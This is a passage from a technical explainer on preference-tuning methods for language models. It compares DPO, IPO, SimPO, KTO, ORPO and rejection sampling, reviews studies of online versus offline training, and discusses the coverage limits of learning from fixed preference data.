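$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(h_\theta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big]$$

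The log-ratio $h_\theta$ now has a finite target, and exceeding it increases the loss. With $\tau=0.5$ the target is 1, so if every label favours A, training stops with A's probability at 0.731.

IPO gets this stability by maximising a chance of winning rather than the reward. With the original mix of labels, 73.1% for A, it therefore settles at 0.614 instead of 0.881. For the same reason, $\tau$ and $\beta$ are on different scales, so setting them to the same value gives different strengths of regularisation. Published versions of the loss also differ. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) multiplies the log-ratio by the penalty constant and uses a target of ½, which gives the same minimum. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses a target of 1, which is equivalent to halving the constant.

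The finite target does not keep the whole policy close to the reference either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO control only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. Both responses could lose most of their probability to responses outside the dataset while the ratio stayed on target.

### Other losses on stored responses

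SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss. In Raheja and Pochhi's version, the loss for a pair is $\max(0,\,1-\beta h_\theta)$. A pair contributes nothing to the loss once the implicit reward of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by at least 1. Unlike IPO, SLiC-HF doesn't penalize the policy for widening the gap further.

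For the two wine-stain answers, the three losses have their minima at quite different policies:

| Loss | A's probability if 73.1% of labels favour A | A's probability if every label favours A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.881 | approaches 1 |
| IPO, $\tau=0.5$ | 0.614 | 0.731 |
| SLiC-HF margin, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 or higher |

The margin loss matches the RLHF optimum in the middle column only because the margin happens to equal the true reward difference. It would also give 0.881 for a 55% majority, because it depends only on which answer the majority prefers. DPO and IPO preserve some information about how strongly people prefer A.

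Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference policy. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to win by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If a 20-token answer has a log-probability of −30 and a 60-token answer has −72, the short answer is far more probable as a whole, but the long one scores higher per token, at −1.2 against −1.5. Raheja and Pochhi describe this normalisation as a remedy for models' tendency to become wordy. They also list the margin as SimPO's form of regularisation. Unlike IPO's loss, however, SimPO's continues to fall after the chosen response's score exceeds the rejected one's by more than $\gamma$, so one-sided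 labels can still push the gap up without limit.

SimPO saves little memory over DPO when DPO's reference probabilities are precomputed. The larger difference is theoretical: DPO's derivation from the KL-penalised objective does not apply to SimPO, which has no term that ties the policy to a starting distribution.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single responses marked as good or bad rather than pairs. This suits data such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in a chat product, where the same prompt rarely has two rated answers. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and its loss function accordingly treats good and bad examples differently. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, so the developer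 needs neither a separate fine-tuning stage nor a reference policy. The preference term compares the odds of the two responses, where the odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$.

| Method | Training data | Reference policy in the loss | Main change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | compared pairs | yes | a finite target for the log-ratio; no Bradley-Terry assumption |
| SLiC-HF | compared pairs | yes, in Raheja and Pochhi's version | a margin, beyond which a pair has no effect |
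| KTO | single responses marked good or bad | yes | no pairs needed |
| SimPO | compared pairs | no | score per token, plus a margin |
| ORPO | compared pairs | no | supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one stage |
| Rejection sampling | sampled responses with reward scores | no | supervised training on the best responses only |

### Filtering by reward, then supervised training

Rejection sampling still uses a reward model but has no preference loss. In Lambert's outline, developers generate several responses to each prompt, score them with the reward model, and fine-tune the language model on the ones they keep. The method is offline if they generate all the responses before training starts.

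The number of responses per prompt takes over the role of $\beta$. If we draw three answers to the shirt question from the reference policy and keep the best, we get A unless all three are B, so A's share is $1-0.5^3=0.875$, close to the RLHF optimum of 0.881. With two draws A's share is 0.75, and with four it is 0.94. But picking the top answer uses only the order of the scores. If A's reward exceeded B's by just 0.01, A's share would still be 0.875 with three draws, whereas the RLHF optimum would be only 0.505. To reproduce the optimum exactly, developers would have to train on all the samples, weighting each by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

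A developer can also skip the supervised step and do the filtering whenever a user asks a question. Rafailov and colleagues used this best-of-$n$ method as a baseline. On dialogue, DPO performed about as well as best-of-128, which requires generating 128 responses to every question. They also tried the crudest filter, fine-tuning on the chosen response in each stored pair and ignoring the rejected one. On summarisation, this barely improved on the supervised model it started from. The filter is weak because it has only two candidates per prompt, and ignoring the rejected response throws away the comparison.

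### What a low loss guarantees

Developers can compute the DPO loss for any pair of responses, whether they came from the reference policy, another company's model or a person. Rafailov and colleagues used summarisation pairs from a different fine-tuned model than the one they trained, and dialogue pairs from an unidentified large model. For dialogue, they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses so that the reference policy would more closely resemble the source of the data.

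Expected reward is an average over the policy's own responses. The derivation connects it to the DPO loss only at the exact optimum, and only if the assumptions hold. Lowering the loss without reaching that optimum doesn't necessarily raise the policy's expected reward.

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker guarantee that holds away from the optimum. They define accuracy as the share of pairs in which training has raised the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's above its value under the reference policy. If the DPO loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value that any predictor could reach, this accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the best possible. A loss gap of 0.02 therefore guarantees accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best, and a guarantee of 5 points requires a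 gap of 0.00125. The guarantee covers only pairs like those in the dataset, and Wills and colleagues stress that high accuracy doesn't establish that the model generates better responses.

The preferred response may even remain the less likely one. Suppose that the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.05 and B 0.95, with the same rewards and $\beta$ as before. The optimum multiplies A's odds by 7.39, which raises its probability to 0.28, so the policy still usually gives the worse answer. Azar and colleagues prove that the DPO and RLHF optima coincide whenever the Bradley-Terry formula holds, whichever response the reference policy makes more likely, and in this example both give A a probability of 0.28. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from such cases that the two methods optimize the same objective only if the RLHF optimum ranks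 every preferred response higher, which is too strong. The limitation it identifies is real, but RLHF shares it, because the KL penalty preserves part of the reference policy's bias. IPO shares it too, since with $\tau=0.5$ and every label for A, its loss reaches zero when A's probability is just 0.125.

The Bradley-Terry formula can also fail, even when nobody's preferences are circular. Suppose that people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under the formula, each rate corresponds to a score difference of 1, so A must score 2 above C and win 88% of those comparisons. If people choose A over C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results, even though they are consistent with the order A, B, C. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of responses, a sum that is always zero under Bradley-Terry. They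 show that a larger network can remove the error from limited capacity but not the mismatch. Standard RLHF has the same problem because its reward model also assigns each response a single score.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

The derivation's most unrealistic assumption is probably that the policy can be any distribution. A language model has billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) work out the consequences in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. In statistics, an estimator is misspecified if the truth lies outside the set of answers it can return. DPO searches among the implicit rewards that its policy can express. If the true reward isn't one of them, DPO returns the one that best predicts the recorded choices. Which reward that is depends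 on how many times each pair appears in the data.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$. The policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the probability of the first response always lowers that of the second. The reference policy has $\theta=0$ and gives each response probability 1/3, so its average reward is 1. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins because its reward is higher, so DPO makes $\theta$ positive. This lowers the probability of the second response, which has the highest reward but hardly appears in the data.

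With $\beta=10$, training moves $\theta$ to about 0.1 and lowers the average reward to 0.97, even though the labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly, their number is unlimited, and the optimiser finds the true minimum. If nearly all the comparisons are instead between the first two responses, $\theta$ is −0.05 and the average reward rises to 1.02. RLHF with an accurate reward model also reaches about −0.05, whatever the mix of comparisons, because it averages over the policy's own responses.

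The failure requires a lopsided dataset. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO's $\theta$ is about −0.04, which is nearly right. The RLHF result also depends on an accurate reward model, which is hard to learn if the data contain few comparisons with the best response. But the example shows that the mix of pairs affects what DPO optimises as well as how precisely it learns, so a comparison of two datasets should take the mix into account. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) does something similar. It keeps the standard DPO loss and varies only which pairs enter training and in what proportion.

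Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training response, with a penalty that favours corrections that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. The true reward then no longer has to be one the policy can express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered its accuracy in some subjects, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, the gap was smaller, with 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. These results suggest that the corrections help. But the experiments otherwise compare AuxDPO only with IPO and another DPO variant, and without an RLHF run we can't confirm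 that the gain comes from moving closer to the RLHF solution.

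## How large the gap between online and offline training is

When online and offline training start from the same model and the same preference data, online training usually produces the better policy. The size of the gap depends on the task and the measure. In one comparison across 11 benchmarks, PPO beat DPO by only 0.7 points on average, although it was nearly 3 points ahead on coding and 2.5 points behind on truthfulness. Offline training sometimes does better, particularly if the model that judges new responses is unreliable.

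Most comparisons change several things at once. PPO and DPO have different losses, and PPO also adds a reward model, a value model and a lot of sampling. If PPO does better, any of these could be the reason.

### The same loss, online and offline

At Google DeepMind, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss the same and changed only where the responses came from. They used IPO, which can take its pairs from any source. In the offline runs, the policy trained on stored pairs. In the online runs, the policy wrote two responses to each prompt, a preference model picked the better one, and the policy trained on that pair immediately. (A preference model looks at two responses together and predicts which one a judge would prefer, whereas a reward model scores each separately.)

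It wasn't obvious that online training would do better, because it added new responses but no new information about what people want. In most reinforcement learning, an online learner receives the true reward for its actions. In this experiment, its rewards came only from a model fitted to the same stored comparisons that the offline learner used.

Asking people to judge every policy would have been too expensive, so Tang and colleagues simulated the human raters. For each of four open datasets, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human labels, then relabelled all the pairs with this "golden" model. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method first used the pairs to train a preference model of the same size as the policy, then used that model to label the policy's new responses. The datasets were OpenAI's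 summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena, where users of a public website compare two chatbots.

The golden model evaluated each policy by comparing its responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent policy. The opponent had trained online against the golden model itself, so even a 50% win rate would be a very good result.

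Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the supervised fine-tuned policy, so that a method wouldn't look better simply because it trained for longer or had a weaker penalty. For both online and offline training, the win rate first rose and then fell as the divergence grew, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often. Their best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, by a wide margin on summarisation and helpfulness and a smaller one on Chat Arena and harmlessness.

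The tuning, if anything, favoured offline training. Tang and colleagues tried three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths for the offline method, and pooled the results. For the online method they used a single configuration, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task. The experiment's main weakness is that it scored policies with the golden model, which only imitates human raters, so a policy that scores well may not please people equally well. The policies were also small, even for 2024.

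### Shuffling the online data

Online training may do better only because the policy sees a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run (4,000 updates of 32 pairs each). They then trained a new policy on this fixed dataset, starting from the same supervised model.

If the new policy gets the pairs in their original order, it makes the same updates as the online run and reaches the same result. Tang and colleagues confirmed this, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware. They then shuffled the pairs, changing only their order. If variety explained the advantage of online training, the shuffled pairs should have worked equally well, but they generally did little better than the ordinary offline data. The exception was Chat Arena, where they came close to matching the online run.

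In the original order, each pair contains two responses that the policy was likely to generate at that step, so the update moves probability between responses it is likely to generate. After shuffling, the first batch may include responses from step 3,900, which the untrained policy would almost never generate, and the last batch may include responses from step 10, which the policy stopped generating long before.

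When Tang and colleagues slightly shuffled the order of the data, performance stayed about the same. It dropped only when they shuffled the data substantially. This suggests that a policy can learn from slightly stale responses, which researchers at Meta later tested directly by regenerating responses at intervals.

The shuffling test leaves at least two possible explanations for why order matters. The original order keeps the data on-policy, but it also runs from worse responses to better ones. Tang and colleagues point out that shuffling can put poor early responses at the end of training, where they may do harm. Training a policy with different starting weights on the ordered pairs could separate these explanations, because it would see the same progression but the responses would no longer be its own.

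The test also gives both learners the same data, but that data may not be equally useful to each. A policy trained on shuffled pairs takes a different path through training and may start to write responses that appear nowhere in the saved data. In the online run, the preference model would label such responses as soon as the policy wrote them, whereas the shuffled run has no labels to correct them.

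The result also depends on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary supervised training on the better response in each pair, ignoring the worse one. Online training still beat offline training on most datasets, but training on the shuffled pairs now matched the online run, so with this loss it was enough to have the right responses in the data. A plausible reason is that supervised training makes a good response more likely even if the policy would rarely generate it, whereas IPO only adjusts the ratio between the two responses' probabilities.

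### Data from a better policy

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the gap arises because the stored responses aren't very good. They had the final online policy, which had a high win rate, write both responses in each pair, and labelled the pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these much better responses gave a policy only slightly better than the supervised model it started from, and far worse than the policy that wrote the data.

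They then varied the source of each response separately:

| First response from | Second response from | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| original dataset | original dataset | hard to beat |
| supervised model | online policy after 800 updates | similar; the better of the two depends on the dataset |
| online policy after 800 updates | online policy after 4,000 updates | worse than with one response from the supervised model |
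| online policy after 4,000 updates | online policy after 4,000 updates | low win rates throughout |

The original dataset counts as close to the supervised model because Tang and colleagues fine-tuned that model on both responses in every pair. Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair resembled what the policy already wrote. A bigger difference in quality between the two responses didn't help by itself.

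When a loss depends only on comparisons, learning which of two responses is better has little effect on what the policy writes if it would write neither. A developer may therefore get less from preference pairs written by a much stronger model than from pairs written by their own model, even though the stronger model's responses are better. Supervised training is different because it copies good responses directly.

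### Choosing a response and writing one

A policy trained on comparisons can also choose between responses by picking the one with the higher implicit reward. Offline methods train the policy to make these choices, so one might expect a policy that chooses more accurately to write better responses too.

Tang and colleagues found no such connection. On the stored pairs, the offline policies agreed with the golden model 60–70% of the time. The online policies agreed slightly less than half the time, yet they wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy and win rate were barely related. Changing an offline method so that the policy ranks stored pairs more accurately may therefore not improve its responses.

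Because IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, a policy can improve its ranking even while the preferred response becomes less likely. This happened in the experiments, where the preferred responses in the stored pairs became less likely in every run, with the largest drop in the offline runs.

In online training, every pair consists of responses the policy has just written, so the policy can't improve its ranking just by suppressing text it never writes. The pairs change as its output changes. According to Tang and colleagues, this is also why the online policies never became good at ranking the stored pairs, which looked less and less like their own output.

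Neither the online nor the offline policies ranked pairs of their own responses significantly better than chance. A policy at the theoretical optimum should rank its own responses well if the judge's preferences are consistent, so even the online runs probably ended far from the optimum that IPO's derivation assumes.

### Larger policies

Scaling up the policy narrowed the gap but didn't remove it. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on three of the tasks, with the same 770-million-parameter preference model as judge, and compared each method's best results at each size. On summarisation and helpfulness, the gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank slowly, while the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data shrank much faster. Chat Arena showed no clear trend.

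This suggests that for larger models, the contents of the data may matter more and the order less. But the evidence is weak, because the larger policies used smaller batches and fewer training steps to save compute. With only three model sizes, it also isn't clear whether the remaining gap would close or level off.

### DPO against PPO

Two other papers from 2024 compared the complete methods that developers were choosing between at the time. The first, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), tried to explain why DPO often led on academic benchmarks even though ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO.

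Part of the answer was that researchers hadn't been getting the best out of PPO. Xu and colleagues improved it with large batches, normalised advantages and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all of their experiments, which ranged from dialogue to competitive programming. On CodeContest, a set of difficult programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4%, submitting up to ten of 1,000 sampled programs for each problem. The previous figure of 16.4% came from AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter model that DeepMind built for such problems, so the six-point improvement doesn't measure the gap between PPO and DPO.

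Xu and colleagues also prove that any policy PPO can reach from a given preference dataset minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that do so. This is because DPO's loss does not constrain the probability of responses that are missing from the dataset. In their example, the reference policy gives one such response zero probability. A policy that gives it a probability of 0.9 can still minimise the DPO loss, but PPO's KL penalty rules that policy out.

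This is an extreme case, since a real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability. The proof also covers only which policies minimise the loss, not which of them training will reach. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data. In experiments with language models, they found that DPO did better when the stored responses were closer to the model's own output, which is consistent with what Tang and colleagues found for IPO.

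The second paper, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), has the most useful numbers. It started from TÜLU 2 13B, an open model based on Meta's Llama 2, and varied the data, the algorithm and the reward model separately. To compare algorithms, it trained one model with DPO and one with PPO on each of five datasets. PPO's reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, and PPO's prompts came from the same dataset, but the loss and the compute still differed. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks, and the last three columns give PPO's lead over DPO in points.

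| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on web answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (website users) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar (labels from a model) | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback (labels from a model) | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

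PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, but never by more than 1.2 points. It also did better at coding on all five. Its average advantage in safety, 2.3 points, comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena. Training on that dataset made the model much less safe, but safety fell less with PPO than with DPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods were nearly equal on safety.

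PPO was also 1.3 points better at reasoning on average. Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO-trained models were far more likely to work through math problems step by step, even without examples of this in the prompt. This may explain some of the gain.

The data mattered much more than the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on each of 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the overall average by only 0.6 points, although accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 53% to 58%.

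A third paper from the same year, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, studied when on-policy samples help. According to Tang and colleagues, online training brings no clear gain when the stored data already include the kind of response that the reward model scores highest. For example, if the reward model scores 20-word summaries highest and the dataset contains many of them, the policy can learn to write them from the stored pairs. If every stored summary is 100 words long, the policy would have to generate shorter ones to learn that they score better. This may be one reason why the gap varies so much between datasets.

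### When the judge can't judge new responses

Online training relies on scores for responses that nobody has labelled, and those scores may be wrong. In DeepMind's experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the stored data, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of online sampling.

Training on fixed data can outperform online training when the judge is weaker. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) wanted to reduce the number of human labels that preference training needs, so they trained a half-billion-parameter model on 30% of the human comparisons and used it to label the rest. They then trained a larger model on these labels with a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs where the small model was confident. This worked well on stored pairs, often better than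 training on human labels.

They then tried the same method online, where a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family generated new pairs for the small model to rank. The scores below show how often a separate reward model rated the trained policy's response above that of the supervised model it started from, so 50% means no improvement.

| Responses | Judge | Anthropic dialogues | Reddit summaries |
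|---|---|---|---|
| stored | small model, trained on 30% of the labels | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| new | small model, trained on 30% of the labels | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| new | dedicated reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |

With the small model as judge, online training did worse than offline training on both datasets, and on summaries it left the policy worse than before. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the policy's new responses and the stored responses from which the small model had learned to judge. When they plotted numerical representations of the text, the two kinds of response fell in quite different regions.

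The offline figures in this comparison conflict with figures elsewhere in the paper, where 61.3% and 56.6% are the results for a different model, OPT-13B, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 73.3% and 62.7%. If the Qwen figures are the right ones, training on fixed data gained about 18 and 16 points instead of 6 and 10. The ranking is the same either way, and online training with the dedicated reward model is first.

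The difference between the small model and the dedicated reward model probably lies in what each had learned from. Size doesn't explain it, since both had about half a billion parameters, and neither does the weighting by confidence, since the results without it were similar. Afzali and colleagues didn't use the dedicated reward model to label the stored pairs, so we can't tell how much of the 85.3% came from new responses and how much from better labels.

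### An agent trained only on stored data

The case for offline training is stronger where sampling is slow and expensive. A deep research agent, for example, answers difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and sometimes running code over many steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent entirely offline. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 recorded research sessions by stronger models, then applied DPO to about 21,000 pairs of sessions. The fine-tuned agent had produced both sessions in each pair, so the pairs were on-policy when DPO began.

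The closest rival among small agents is WebExplorer-8B, which trained with online reinforcement learning and which Zhou and colleagues tested themselves.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker-8B (offline) | WebExplorer-8B (online) |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 61.7 | 58.0 |

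Each agent scores higher on three of the six benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning isn't necessary for a strong research agent, and the scores support that for agents of this size. But the two agents learned from different data, so the table doesn't show what online training would have added to OffSeeker. Most of OffSeeker's ability came from fine-tuning on the recorded sessions, after which it already scored 47.6 on GAIA and 60.0 on WebWalkerQA, before DPO.

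We can better estimate the effect of each method by comparing scores from before and after the last training stage, for agents where both are available. Most of the figures for other agents come from their developers or other papers, so test conditions may differ between rows.

| Agent | Last stage | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
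| OffSeeker-8B | DPO | +3.9 | +2.4 | +2.2 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| DeepDive-9B | online reinforcement learning | – | −0.6 | +0.7 | – | +3.0 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B-A3B | online reinforcement learning | +8.1 | +15.8 | +10.9 | +6.7 | – |

Online training added almost nothing to DeepDive on two of three benchmarks but a great deal to WebSailor-v2, a larger model. DPO's gains were small but consistent. A good offline agent therefore shows that a team without the budget for online training can still build a competitive small agent, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit from online training.

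Zhou and colleagues measured that budget in a trial run with GRPO. Fifty updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs, or 1,070 to 1,600 GPU-hours in total. They count the search fees of offline training as zero, which leaves out the searches needed to record the sessions. Their tasks needed 11.2 tool calls on average, so 33,000 sessions would take about 370,000 calls, not counting sessions that failed the quality checks. By comparison, the $350 for GRPO bought about 350,000 searches at their price of $1 per thousand. However, Zhou and colleagues have released the recorded sessions, so other teams can reuse them without paying for the searches again.

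### Equal compute

None of the comparisons by Tang, Ivison, Afzali or Zhou and their colleagues gives both methods the same total compute. Tang and colleagues chose to compare policies at equal KL divergence instead, and acknowledged that online training needs more compute for sampling and the preference model. Ivison and colleagues used the same data and starting model for both methods, so PPO used more compute in every row of their table.

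In the DeepMind experiments, some offline runs lasted 20,000 updates, five times as long as the online run. If each update took the same compute in both, the online run would use more compute than these offline runs only if sampling and judging took more than four-fifths of the compute in each online step. That seems unlikely, because the responses were short. So more offline updates alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap, especially since policies that moved too far from the starting model got worse.

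But a team can use the savings from offline training for something other than more updates, such as better preference data. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, switching from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback raised DPO's average by 3.2 points, more than PPO added on any of the five datasets. For a general chat model like theirs, better data may well be a better use of a limited budget than online sampling. For an agent that improves as much as WebSailor-v2 did, online sampling could easily be the better use.

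## What fixed data leaves undetermined

An offline preference loss does not directly limit the probability of responses outside the dataset, so training can lower the loss while making the policy more likely to produce text that nobody has judged.

### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each and C a probability of 0.10. In the dataset, A beats B every time and C never appears. The table compares two policies that DPO might produce with $\beta=0.1$.

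| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.494 | 0.57 |
| Second | 0.0089 | 0.0001 | 0.991 | 0.494 | 2.24 |

Both trained policies make A 89 times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss. But the first policy nearly always answers with A, and the second nearly always answers with C, which could be an excellent answer or gibberish.

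The KL penalty in the RLHF objective does differ between the two policies, because it is an average over each policy's own responses. About 99% of the second policy's samples would be C, each with a log-ratio of $\log(0.991/0.10)\approx 2.29$. The penalty, including the factor $\beta$, is about 0.22 for the second policy and 0.06 for the first. The second policy would therefore score higher on the RLHF objective only if the reward model scored C about 0.2 higher than A.

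The reward model could make that mistake, because it wasn't trained on any comparison with C either. Sampling from the policy shows that it now produces C, but a person or an automated evaluator still has to judge whether C is good.

The ambiguity can also arise when the labels are split between A and B. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), A beats B once and B beats A once. If the reference policy makes A and B equally likely, every policy that also makes them equally likely minimises the DPO loss, even one that almost always answers with C.

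### How much coverage each method needs

Coverage describes how well the stored responses represent the ones that a good policy would write. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods need more coverage than online RLHF. The analysis assumes that the reference policy generated the stored responses, so it measures coverage by the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. A ratio of 1,000 means that the policy is 1,000 times as likely as the reference policy to write that response.

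They define two conditions. Global coverage requires a limit on this ratio for every policy, prompt and response:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for all }\pi$$

Partial coverage requires a limit, $C_{\varepsilon}$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$. In the three-response example, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 10, because a policy that always gives response C makes it ten times as likely as the reference does. If the reference never produced response C, there would be no finite limit.

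Song and colleagues show that DPO can then fail completely, even if its implicit reward is almost exactly right on the stored responses. Suppose the optimal policy divides its probability between responses A and B, and DPO underestimates both rewards by 0.01. With $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to C, a response the reference policy never generates, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. Xu and colleagues made a similar point earlier, but their example relied on unanimous labels and arbitrarily large reward errors.

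If the coverage conditions do hold, both methods have a guarantee. Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. The gap between the optimal policy and the trained one, measured on the RLHF objective, is then at most

$$O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}\big)\ \text{for DPO},\qquad O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}\big)\ \text{for RLHF}$$

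The limit for RLHF is never worse, because the policies within a given KL divergence are a subset of all policies.

RLHF can rely on the weaker condition because its KL divergence is bounded. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reference policy has an average reward of at least $-R$ and no KL penalty, so the optimal policy's average reward minus its penalty must also be at least $-R$. Since its average reward can't exceed $R$, its penalty can't exceed $2R$, and its KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. DPO has no such bound because its implicit reward is a log-ratio, which can be arbitrarily large, and its loss never measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses.

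### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

A real language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage technically always holds and the infinite penalty never occurs. But the constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ can be enormous. GPT-2 has roughly $10^{113}$ possible 24-token continuations, so at least one must have a probability of $10^{-113}$ or less. If the policy could be any distribution, $C_{\text{glo}}$ would be at least $10^{113}$, and the guarantee for DPO would be useless.

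The guarantee for RLHF can be useless too. Song and colleagues point out that a policy with a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ can still have a ratio as high as $\exp(\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x))$ for some response. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, so the ratio could reach $e^{40}$, or about $10^{17}$, for a response that the policy gives half the time. Their result is informative only if $C_\varepsilon$ is reasonably small, which is hard to check for a real model. The theorem gives a good reason to expect online training to be more reliable, but it doesn't establish how much more.

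The limit on the reward is more realistic, because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards during training. Without this limit, a reward model could give C an arbitrarily high score, and RLHF would fail on the same kind of example. The theorem also assumes that RLHF finds the exact optimum of its objective, whereas PPO takes a limited number of noisy steps towards it.

Coverage in this sense also treats responses as unrelated. In a neural network, learning about one response changes the probabilities of similar ones, which can help. Song and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 responses that shared 16 features, with preference data on only 50 of them. The best response wasn't among those 50, but both DPO and online RL made it more likely. In a second simulation, with 500 responses that shared no features and data on half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen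 responses without any information about which were good. A real language model is probably somewhere between these two cases, so the number of stored responses alone is a poor measure of how well the data cover the task.

### Adding a penalty on fresh samples

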